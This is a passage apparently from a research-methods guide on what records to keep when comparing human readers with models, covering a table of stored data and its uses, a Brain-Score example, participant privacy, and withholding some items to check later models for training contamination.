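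| Every individual answer, with the reader's code, version, order, response time and confidence | Refit the model, compare items and try other exclusion rules |
| Each panel member's verdict on each edit | Repeat the analysis with a stricter or looser standard of validity |
| The model's full output on every run, with its exact version and the date | Rescore answers and calculate error consistency |
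| The analysis code | Find mistakes |

Missing records of this kind have limited later work. Klein and colleagues wanted to recalculate error consistency for Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely image models resemble the brain, but nobody had stored the models' individual answers. They had to estimate the uncertainty from summary scores and extra assumptions.

Readers' platform IDs and anything else that could identify them should stay private. Later models may train on the published items, so researchers can withhold a random fifth of the items and compare a new model's accuracy on the public and private ones before relying on its score.
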